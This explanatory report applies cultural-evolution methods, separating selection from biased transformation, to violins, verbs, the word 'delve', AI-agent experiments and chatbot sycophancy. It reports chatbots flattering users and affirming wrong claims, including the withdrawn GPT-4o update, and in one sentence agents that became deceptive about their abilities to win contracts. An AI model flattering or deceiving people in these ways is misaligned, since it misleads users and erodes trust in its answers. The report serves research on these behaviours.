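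Selection reached that point sooner in larger populations, where the best person to copy is likely to be further ahead. When the upward lean acted alone, population size made no difference. When both processes acted together, size had a weaker effect than under selection alone.

Mesoudi suggests using this to reinterpret a long dispute over whether larger societies have more complex culture. Some studies find that they have more complex technology, but one finds that they don't have more complex folk tales. Both findings could be right if selection matters more for tools and transformation matters more for stories. But estimates of past population sizes are often poor, and a record from a single population cannot show the effect of size.

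An AI developer could run the comparison deliberately. Suppose it trains several candidates for each release and always releases the one that users like best, which happens to be the most flattering. If the candidates' flattery scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the most flattering of three will score about 0.08 above the mean on average, and the most flattering of thirty about 0.20 above it. A bias in training would add the same amount however many candidates the developer trained. If flattery rose faster when the developer trained more candidates, that would be evidence of selection among them.

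Mesoudi's favourite real example of selection is the pair of holes in the body of a violin. The holes were circular in the violin's tenth-century ancestors and had become *f*-shaped by the eighteenth century, which greatly improved the sound. A study he discusses measured the holes over time and found that their shape changed very gradually. The changes were small enough to be accidents of imperfect craftsmanship. In Mesoudi's interpretation, makers copied the violins that happened to sound better, so these accidents accumulated over the centuries without anyone deliberately reshaping the holes to improve the sound.

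He supports this with two makers who tried to redesign the violin from scientific principles in the early nineteenth century. Savart built a trapezoidal violin and Chanot a guitar-shaped one. Both sounded worse than the standard design, and nobody makes them now. The link between a hole's shape and a violin's sound is too obscure for a maker to work out, so makers are unlikely to have favoured the better shape without knowing it.

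This last argument is stronger than the one from gradualness. A slow change is compatible with random errors, but also with a small consistent bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that the length of a copied hole typically differs from the original's by 1 millimetre in either direction, and that copies are also 0.1 millimetres longer on average. Nobody would notice the bias by comparing one violin with its original, but over 100 generations it would lengthen the hole by 10 millimetres without any selection. Detecting it would take about 400 pairs of originals and copies, enough to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.05 millimetres.

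Mesoudi contrasts the violin with blood-letting, which arose independently in many societies. In one set of experiments, people retelling a story about an accidental cut sometimes turned it into a story about blood-letting, which shows that transformation in that direction occurs. But Mesoudi warns that most transmission-chain experiments can detect only transformation. They can make attraction a plausible explanation of a historical change without ruling out selection.

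### Regular and irregular verbs

Language has some of the best frequency records of any human trait, because linguists have collected large amounts of dated text. Newberry and colleagues used one such collection in 2017 to ask why some English verbs change between irregular and regular past tenses, such as *snuck* and *sneaked*. They tracked 36 verbs over 200 years of American English and reported that selection was acting on 6 of them.

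They used the Frequency Increment Test from population genetics, which Karjus, Kirby and colleagues explain in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018). If a form's share changes only by chance, or drift, its rises and falls should average zero. Chance changes tend to be larger when the share is near 50 per cent and when more time passes between measurements. The investigator divides each change by a quantity that allows for this, then checks whether the average result is further from zero than chance would explain. If it is, the investigator rejects drift.

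But a test that rejects drift does not show that selection caused the change. Mesoudi points out that a directional change in a verb is equally consistent with biased transformation. Speakers might choose *sneaked* over *snuck* after hearing both, which is selection, or they might hear *snuck* and say *sneaked* because they apply the usual rule, which is biased transformation. The test cannot separate selection from attraction in the invented flattery record either. The record's three changes, rescaled, are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.21, and the test rejects drift with a *p*-value of about 0.006, but selection alone and attraction alone both fit the record exactly.

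Karjus and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that the results depend partly on how researchers group years into periods. Grouping is necessary because a verb may not occur in every year. For the verb *light*, Newberry and colleagues used ten periods, the longest covering 1810 to 1863 and the shortest 1994 to 2009. When Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 different groupings, usually three to seven verbs appeared to be under selection, much as before, but the list of verbs changed. Only four (*light*, *smell*, *sneak* and *wake*) passed the test under most groupings.

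So Newberry and colleagues' broad finding that chance explains much of the change in these verbs is fairly secure, but the conclusion about any particular verb often isn't. Karjus and colleagues attribute part of this uncertainty to the lack of real generations in such data. Nobody knows which earlier uses of *sneaked* led to a later one, so researchers treat all the uses within a period as a generation and those in the next period as its offspring.

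### The rise and fall of "delve"

The word *delve* is a test case involving AI. Early versions of ChatGPT used it far more than people did. People then began to use it more, and later, in some settings, less. In *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, Han (2026) reviews the evidence and asks what can explain the reversal. The population here is human speakers, and AI models are one source of the words they hear.

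The evidence that people have come to use ChatGPT's favoured words more often is fairly strong. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT particularly favoured became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. Speech is useful evidence here because words could become more common in writing simply because people paste in text that a model wrote. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, in which people who met a word in conversation with an AI were more likely to use it afterwards.

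The fall is harder to explain. In the data from Yakura and colleagues, *delve* became less common in several categories of podcast. But later GPT models had also begun using the word much less, and at about the same time the public had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. People may have used it less because they met it less often, or because they did not want to sound like a chatbot. Han concludes that the trajectory does not isolate the cause.

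The balance between two variants from earlier in this reference, in which the share settles at *u*/*s*, shows how the two causes can lead to the same place. Suppose that in each period 2 per cent of speakers who don't use *delve* pick it up from AI models, and that the word has a copying disadvantage of 0.2 among people. Its users then settle at 10 per cent of speakers. If the models halve their use of the word, so that only 1 per cent pick it up, the share falls to 5 per cent. It also falls to 5 per cent if the models change nothing but people's growing distaste doubles the disadvantage to 0.4. (All these numbers are invented.)

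The paths differ a little. After one period the share is 9.1 per cent if the models have changed and 8.1 per cent if people have. But we could use that difference only if we knew the rates before the change and were sure that only one of them had changed, and in the real case both probably did.

Written records have the same problem. Geng and Trotta found that several words known to be typical of ChatGPT became less common in academic writing after early 2024, which they think could reflect authors adapting or editing. Han notes that such data can't show whether an author avoided *delve* or let a model write the paragraph and then deleted the word.

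Han proposes comparisons that could separate the causes. If supply from the models matters, people's use of a word should change some time after the models' use does, and change more among people who use the models more. If reputation matters, words that the public associates with AI should decline more than other words that the models favour equally. The second comparison requires a set of words, for example twenty, with the same history in the models but different degrees of notoriety, because a single word such as *delve* has only one reputation at a time.

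### Data that would settle the matter

All these methods are meant to make up for the lack of a genealogy. Kandler and Crema say that directly determining how people learn from each other would require detailed data on who learns from whom, and that such data are hard to obtain outside experiments. For flattery, an investigator would need to know which models descended from which, how many descendants each left, and how much each parent and descendant flatters.

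In another invented example, 100 of 500 models flatter in one generation and 159 of 530 do in the next, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. The table gives three genealogies that would produce this rise.

| Genealogy | Children of the 100 flattering models | Children of the 400 blunt models | Blunt models' children that flatter | Flattering children in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 159 | 371 | 0 | 159 |
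| Attraction alone | 106 | 424 | 53 | 159 |
| Both | 130 | 400 | 29 | 159 |

A frequency record contains only the last column, which is the same in every row. The other columns make it easy to tell selection from attraction. In the row for both processes, flattering models leave 1.3 children each and blunt ones leave 1, so *s* is 0.3. Of the blunt models' children, 29 in 400 flatter, so *m* is 0.0725. In the Price equation, selection contributes about 4.5 of the 10 percentage points and transmission about 5.5. The investigator can recalculate the rates for each generation, so they need not be assumed constant.

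With a frequency record, an investigator often needs only part of a genealogy to tell selection from attraction. Suppose the investigator tests a random sample of blunt models' children and finds that about 7 per cent flatter. That gives *m*, and if flattering models' children all flatter, the rise from 20 to 30 per cent then gives an *s* of about 0.3. Alternatively, download or training records might show how many descendants each kind of model leaves. The investigator could then calculate *s* from those records and use it with the frequency record to find *m*.

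Some errors are easy to make even with good records. The data have to include models that left no descendants, because these are often the clearest evidence of selection. A register that lists only models with offspring would omit them, much as the shortened list of Australian names omitted the rare ones. The flattery test also has to be reliable. If it wrongly labels one blunt model in twenty as flattering, faithful copies of blunt models will seem to turn flattering 5 per cent of the time, which looks just like attraction.

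Even a complete genealogy does not show what process made a copy faithful. Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, point out that learners who copy what they see and learners who reconstruct what they think is relevant will often produce the same data in a typical chain experiment. They propose a design in which copying and reconstruction lead to different results.

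The necessary data are easier to get for AI systems than for portraits or verbs. The Hugging Face repository records the parents of many open models, and anyone who still has the files of both parent and child can give them the same flattery test, even years after the copying. Companies with closed models can do the same if they keep their old versions and the candidates they rejected. Outsiders usually have only the released models, and they can no longer test a model once the company withdraws it.

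## What have experiments with populations of AI agents shown?

Researchers usually cannot distinguish selection from attraction using trait frequencies alone, but they can design experiments that eliminate one of the two. They can eliminate selection by giving every item exactly one copy, or attraction by having people pass items on unaltered. Psychologists used both methods on human participants before anyone used them on AI agents.

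Eriksson and Coultas (2014) used both methods in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, described earlier, and found a bias towards disgusting stories whether people retold them or chose among them. The stories were based on urban legends and came in more and less disgusting versions. In one story, which the Cultural Evolution Society quotes in its teaching material, a woman called Jasmine goes back to clean up her kitchen. In one version she finds maggots in the flour she has used, and in the other she tastes the cake mix and finds it better than ever.

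Eriksson and Coultas divided transmission into three phases. As Stubbersfield (2022) explains them, people choose what to attend to, then store it in memory and retrieve it, and then choose what to pass on. The retelling experiment involved only the memory phase, and the other experiment involved only the two choice phases.

Acerbi and Mesoudi add that selection seems to have had the larger effect. Low-disgust material had vanished by the end of the chains in which people chose stories, but some remained in the chains in which people retold them. The comparison is rather loose, because declining to pass on a story removes it all at once, while forgetting removes it bit by bit.

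Eriksson and Coultas describe all three phases, including memory, as places where cultural selection can operate, but Acerbi and Mesoudi reclassified the retelling as attraction. The experiments separate the two routes whichever terms are used, and other researchers have used the same division. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, tested memory with chains of 60 people, and tested the choices by asking people to rank their interest in reading a story and in passing it on.

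### A market with a neutral condition

The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which required multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

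One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time in the first market and answer in 100 tokens in the second. The agents never learned the rules, their balances or whether their answers were right, so they could not adapt to the market during their lifetimes. The neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

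Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages.

| | Accuracy rewarded | Tokens charged | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
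| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though wrong answers were not penalized there, because the agents that left more descendants used fewer tokens. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was nearly as high in the neutral condition, so the markets did not create it. The selection term for accuracy in the Price equation was therefore negative, although nobody was selecting for wrong answers.

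The prompts inherited late in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and "double-check your calculations". Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The model that rewrote the prompts produced both kinds without any information about the market, and bankruptcy and profit determined which variants lasted.

To find out how much of this was due to selection, Pilgrim and colleagues compared the last round of each market with the last round of the neutral condition. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. They attribute these three changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market, because the final figures of 443 and 383 tokens were too close to rule out chance (*p* = 0.212).

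### What the neutral condition can and cannot show

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points, slightly more than it fell in the token market. Nothing in the neutral condition favoured accurate agents, so a consistent rise would mean that rewriting itself tends to make prompts better at arithmetic, which is attraction. But the rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for having run twelve tests, which raised the *p*-value from 0.039 to 0.117.

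This result leaves open whether there was attraction. The best estimate of the drift is still 29 points. Ten runs are few, and their results vary a good deal because, when the program picks agents at random, luck determines which prompts spread. The same average rise over forty runs might well be statistically significant. Token use also rose, which is consistent with a rewriting model that tends to elaborate, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias of this kind.

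Accuracy rose by 57 points when the market rewarded it and by 29 in the neutral condition, where nothing did. Attraction of this kind happens only when the program rewrites a prompt, and it did so much less often in the accuracy market. Few agents went bankrupt there once most were right more than 80 per cent of the time, so an average run had about 19 replacements after the first round, compared with 48 in the neutral condition. The 28-point difference between the two gains therefore does not isolate the effect of selection.

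If drift were proportional to the number of replacements, the neutral figure would imply that attraction accounted for about 11 points of the rise in the accuracy market and selection for the other 46. This estimate isn't reliable either, because it assumes that rewriting improves every prompt equally. The parent prompts in the market were unusually accurate, and a prompt that already gets 94 per cent of answers right has little room to improve. Rewriting might even make such prompts worse, in which case selection would account for more than the whole rise.

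The comparison is fairer for the token market, where turnover was almost exactly the same as in the neutral condition. The token market population also moved in the opposite direction from the drift, so the kind of attraction seen in the neutral condition cannot explain the fall in accuracy. If anything, that attraction made the fall smaller.

A better control for the accuracy market would remove as many agents as the market did, in the same rounds, but choose those agents, and the parents of the new ones, at random. That would correct for turnover but not for the quality of the parents. Comparing each new agent directly with its own parent would deal with both. The published prompts make this comparison possible, but researchers would have to test the parents on new problems. The program chose parents partly because they had done well, and some had been lucky. Their children would therefore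 tend to score lower than the parents' own records even if the program had copied the prompts word for word, and this would look like attraction towards inaccuracy.

The lineage counts also don't establish selection on their own. In eight of the ten token runs, every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy market also lost slightly more founding lineages than the neutral condition did, despite far fewer replacements. These results show that some agents left many more descendants than others, but not that inherited traits were the reason. A program that let only five agents reproduce would eliminate lineages quickly even if it chose the five at random. The evidence for selection comes from the counts together with the changes in accuracy and token use, which went in the same direction across runs.

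Unusually, the design could have detected either selection or attraction, although it had much more power to detect selection. The experiment used one model, one kind of problem and one instruction for rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted that instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. Another model might rewrite the same prompts with quite different biases.

### Selection without a neutral condition

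Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 donation game experiment had no such control. After each generation, the higher-scoring half of the agents survived and advised the new ones. Over ten generations, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

These models are now old, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest, as it shows why later experimenters wanted a neutral condition. Claude agents may have become more cooperative because generous strategies survived, or because Claude wrote a more generous strategy each time it read another agent's. Pilgrim and colleagues report that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged they could not rule out the second explanation. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs would have tested it. The differences between models do not show which explanation is right, since the models may have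 altered strategies in different directions or supplied different strategies for selection to act on.

An experiment does not need a neutral condition if the experimenter designs the copying process so that its effect is known in advance. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to be either "collective" or "selfish". The models had already written strategies for three games in which individual and common interests conflict. In one, players harvest a shared resource that recovers only if enough of them hold back.

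After each generation of play, every user compared results with one other user and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying was higher the better the other user had done, up to 73 per cent. A user who switched then drew a new strategy from a fixed stock that the chosen model had written under the chosen attitude. The choice of model and the choice of attitude also each had a 0.25 per cent chance per generation of changing at random.

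If payoffs had made no difference, collective users would have averaged about half the population, because the random changes favoured neither attitude. In groups of 64, they ended at 11, 9 and 19 per cent in the three games. Selection must have caused this drop, since nothing else in the simulation pushed them below half. Total payoffs were also low, at between 4 and 23 per cent of the possible range. In groups of four, the collective shares were 40, 18 and 56 per cent, and payoffs were much higher. Willis and colleagues think this is because small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, who then do very well together.

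However, the simulation could not have detected attraction, because users copied "collective" and "selfish" exactly and the strategies behind the words never changed. If real users reworded a collective instruction each time they borrowed it, and it gradually became more selfish, the simulation would not show this. Willis and colleagues do mention "attractors", but in the dynamical-systems sense of states towards which imitation drives the population.

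### Transformation without selection

Transmission chains have the opposite limitation. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues had language models pass texts along chains of 50 steps. They tested six models on twenty starting texts, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so their particular leanings may not apply to current systems.

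The experimenters measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its starting value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for length is

final length = 400 + 0.2 × starting length

A text of 1,000 characters then ends at 600, one of 200 ends at 440, and one of 500 stays at 500. The attractor's position is 500, and its strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.8. If copying errors were as likely to lengthen a text as to shorten it, texts would on average stay about the same length, so the slope would be 1 and the strength zero.

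Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic texts quickly became harmless. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it, so the looser the instruction, the more the model's own biases shaped the text.

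Strength here measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, which is slightly different from how similar the final texts are. Even if the starting text had no effect, the final texts could still vary widely. The straight line also gives only one attractor position, but the positivity of texts in the Llama chains clustered around two values, so the calculated attractor could lie between them, where there are few texts.

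Testing a model on a single step can be misleading about how it behaves over a whole chain. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral produced less toxic texts than the smaller Llama model after the first step, but Llama's texts were much less toxic after nine steps.

Like other transmission chains, this design could detect attraction but not selection. It therefore can't show what would happen if readers preferred and forwarded the toxic versions. The balance between attraction and selection would depend on how strong that preference was, which the chains don't measure.

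Agents can also transform in response to success without any selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on how they had done and rewrote their own instructions. The agents became deceptive about their abilities and won more contracts. No agent replaced another, so if we count agents as the individuals in the population, the change came from transformation, even though competition drove it. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' own market received no feedback, so they could not change in this way.

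### Training on the previous generation's text

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, varied selection in a chain of trained models. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when developers train language models on text from earlier models. The experiments used two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers made the next model by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original on them, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

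They compared three ways of choosing the text. One kept every passage, another kept a random 70 per cent, and the third kept the 70 per cent that scored best on tests of usefulness to a reader. A larger language model scored the passages by checking, for example, whether it could answer questions from a passage and whether the passage contradicted itself.

The random filter serves the same purpose as the neutral condition in Pilgrim's market. It favours no kind of passage, so it isn't selection in the sense used here, although Guo and colleagues call it a generic selection pressure. It shows the effect of giving the next model less text to learn from. Any difference between the results of the random and quality filters must then come from which passages each filter kept.

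Their main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. In the LLaMA chains, the score rose from 0.41 to a peak of 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter, which was not significantly different, and at 0.48 with the quality filter.

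The decline without filtering looks like attraction. When the experimenters began with artificial text whose grammar was completely regular, the score started much higher, at 0.52, but ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 reached from ordinary text. This is what one would expect if training and rewriting pulled text towards an attractor from different starting points. Selection by the quality filter then kept the text away from that attractor.

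The filter scored usefulness and did not directly score grammatical consistency, but consistency survived as well, presumably because the two go together. The reverse happened in the token market, where selection for a trait that required few resources destroyed a valuable one.

Without a filter, the share of regular past tenses in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62 to 87 per cent. Rare irregular forms were replaced first. *Wringed* had replaced *wrung* by the third generation, while *went* largely survived to the tenth. With the quality filter, the share rose only to 71 per cent. If random filtering affected verbs as little as it affected sentence structure, selection for quality greatly slowed the shift towards regular verbs but did not stop it.

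Some of this pull may come from how the experimenters generated text from the models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the standard settings in these experiments made likely words likelier and excluded the least likely ones. Each generation would therefore lose some rare words even if the model had learned its training text perfectly. The pull is still attraction, but a developer could weaken it by changing a setting. Guo and colleagues found that when the setting favoured likely words more strongly, grammatical consistency peaked in the second generation instead of the fourth.

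The scoring model belonged to the same family as one of the models that wrote the text, so it could have given higher scores to passages that resembled its own writing. If so, the same bias would have affected both how the text was written and which passages were chosen, as disgust did in the human experiments. Guo and colleagues repeated the scoring with a model from a different family and report that the effect remained.

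This design could detect both attraction and selection among passages. But it could not detect selection among models, because each generation in a chain contained only one model. If we count models rather than passages as the individuals, even the quality filter is part of transmission, because it changes what a model's only descendant learns.

### Newcomers on a social network for agents

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "attraction" to mean that agents join communities that already suit them, which can happen without anything changing as it is copied. Its "adaptation", in which agents gradually change how they write, is much closer to what this report means by attraction. The title therefore doesn't answer this report's question, although it may seem to.

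This work is also observational rather than experimental. Li and his co-authors analysed posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, over 100 days in early 2026. They measured how similar the posts were within each of 42 forums. Posts became more alike in 23 forums, significantly so in 12, and significantly less alike in 8. Smaller, specialised forums tended to converge, while posts across the whole platform became more varied.

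To see whether agents were changing, the researchers looked at those active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not become significantly more alike in any of the converging forums. Newcomers already resembled their forum in their first post, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 to a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average against 3.4.

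For example, suppose a forum has four agents with similarity scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.4. If the first two leave, the average rises to 0.5, and it stays there if two newcomers who also score 0.5 arrive, even though no agent has changed. If an agent that stays counts as its own descendant, the departures are selection. The arrivals, like new base models trained from scratch, belong to neither term of the Price equation. On Li and colleagues' interpretation, then, forums converge through migration and selection, with little or no attraction in the sense used here.

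The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the title suggests. Agents on Moltbook write each post from a fixed system prompt and the discussion in front of them, and they do not seem to have lasting memories, so they would probably not change much over months. But an agent that can write about anything could adjust to a forum by reading a discussion before writing its first post, and it would then seem to have suited the forum from the start.

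Li and colleagues checked whether newcomers' public profiles could explain the match. In all 42 forums, newcomers' first posts resembled the forum more closely than their profiles did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that agents sort themselves by more than their declared interests, but the same result would be expected if agents adapt as soon as they arrive. One could separate the two explanations by assigning agents to forums at random. If their first posts still matched the forum, the agents would be adapting to it, since they had not chosen it.

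## What explains flattery in deployed chatbots?

Experimenters can decide which agents leave copies and how faithful the copies are. Companies that sell chatbots make both decisions for commercial reasons and publish little about them, so explaining why chatbots flatter people requires piecing together evidence about several possible causes. These include the text that models first learn from, people's ratings of answers, the reward models trained on those ratings, developers' choice of which version to release, users' choice of product, and training on other models' outputs.

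The individuals here are models, including candidates that a company trains but never releases. A developer's choice between two candidates therefore counts as selection, and the effects of training belong to the transmission term.

### How much chatbots flatter

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception.

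Agreement isn't always flattery, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. They generated 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, labelled each claim for validity, and had a language model grade the replies. Its grades matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 275 of 299 test items.

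They tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to more recent ones such as Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The messages were designed to elicit such agreement, so these rates don't reflect everyday use, but the spread matters because selection can act only on differences between models. Neither study was designed to track a company's models across releases, so neither shows whether chatbots have become more flattering over time.

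A single model's rate also depends on what accompanies the user's message. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding slightly lowered the rate. A company that gives its chatbot a memory of each user could therefore make it more flattering without training or replacing the model, and this change would belong to the transmission term. However, the profiles were synthetic, and their effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

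### Pretraining text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it written by people. People flatter one another in writing, so a model could learn to produce flattery in contexts where a person might flatter. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a similar explanation of apparent deception by chatbots in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, arguing that models trained on human text will produce deceptive text in contexts where a person might deceive.

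If that were the whole explanation, we would expect models to flatter about as much as people do, but Cheng and colleagues found that they affirm users considerably more. This is only weak evidence that the explanation is incomplete, because the people in the comparison may write differently from the people whose text the models learned from. For example, a shop's replies to its customers are probably more agreeable than a stranger's advice.

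Pretraining is also hard to classify. A base model trained from scratch has no parent, so the flattery it learns from text belongs to neither term of the Price equation unless we treat the company's previous model as its parent. Companies that train on similar text could end up with similarly flattering models without copying each other or dropping blunt models. To measure how much flattery comes from pretraining, an investigator would have to test base models before developers train them to behave as assistants.

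### Human ratings and reward models

After pretraining, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People choose between answers during this process, but developers don't choose which models to keep or drop. If the training makes each new model more flattering than the one it started from, that change is attraction.

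Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that human ratings encourage flattery. They described pairs of answers by 23 features and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

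Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of ratings. Crowdworkers produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF, part of which Sharma and colleagues had also used. Members of the public voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries produced Community Alignment. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the alternative.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
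|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is harmless, because the agreeable answer is correct when the user is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. So ratings don't always favour flattery, and the result seems to depend on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

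These studies show which way ratings push a model, but not how far. Even a weak preference could have a large effect. Suppose two answers differ only in flattery, and people prefer the flattering one 59 per cent of the time. An accurate reward model will give the flattering answer a higher score, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score will give the flattering answer every time. Real training also has other goals, such as accuracy, that may limit this effect.

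Developers can also replace the reward model with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B under 20 rubrics of this kind and 20 that rewarded the opposite qualities.

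After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent under the rubrics that emphasised these qualities and 36.9 per cent under their opposites. It was higher under the emphasising rubric in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500. Selection among models can't explain the difference, because every run began with the same parent and each rubric produced one child. This is good evidence that a scoring rule can make copies more flattering.

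This result is much weaker evidence about how much ordinary rubrics affect flattery in chatbots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for qualities that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. When they picked 20 qualities at random instead, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Training with a neutral judge gave a sycophancy rate of 37.9 per cent, and even the rubrics chosen for their likely effect raised it by only 2 percentage points.

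### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery in a deployed chatbot comes from an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

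OpenAI's account describes both attraction and selection. The attraction occurred in training, which made the new version more flattering than its parent. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

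OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the new version or keep the old one. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and this decision was selection in favour of the more flattering model.

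Users' approval therefore promoted flattery through both the ratings used in training and the trial before release. The selection term includes every trait of the model a developer keeps, whatever the reason for keeping it. It includes flattery here, even though OpenAI did not choose the model for that trait and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Similarly, in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, accuracy fell without anyone intending it when short answers were profitable.

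The withdrawal was selection in the opposite direction. OpenAI had first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which altered the product's behaviour without replacing the model. By the end of April, users had an earlier version of GPT-4o again. Someone who tested ChatGPT in early April and again in early May might have found no change, although both processes had operated in between.

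Attraction had to come before selection, because OpenAI could not release an unusually flattering candidate until training had produced one. It is harder to say more because the posts give no flattery scores for the two versions, no figures from the user trial and no count of rejected candidates. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would show how much that signal mattered.

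OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to a model separately, then combines them into a single candidate. In April, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have made the model sycophantic. If each trial version counts as a model, OpenAI had already selected among models before the final candidate existed, and that candidate had several parents.

### Users' choice of product

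Users could also make flattery more common by switching from blunt chatbots to flattering ones. This is selection if a model's fitness includes how widely people use it, or if developers keep and build on the models that have the most users.

Cheng and colleagues tested reactions to sycophantic chatbots in two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Selection for flattery would require users to respond this way, but people who say they would use a chatbot again may not return to it or give up a rival. Price, speed and habit also affect which product people use.

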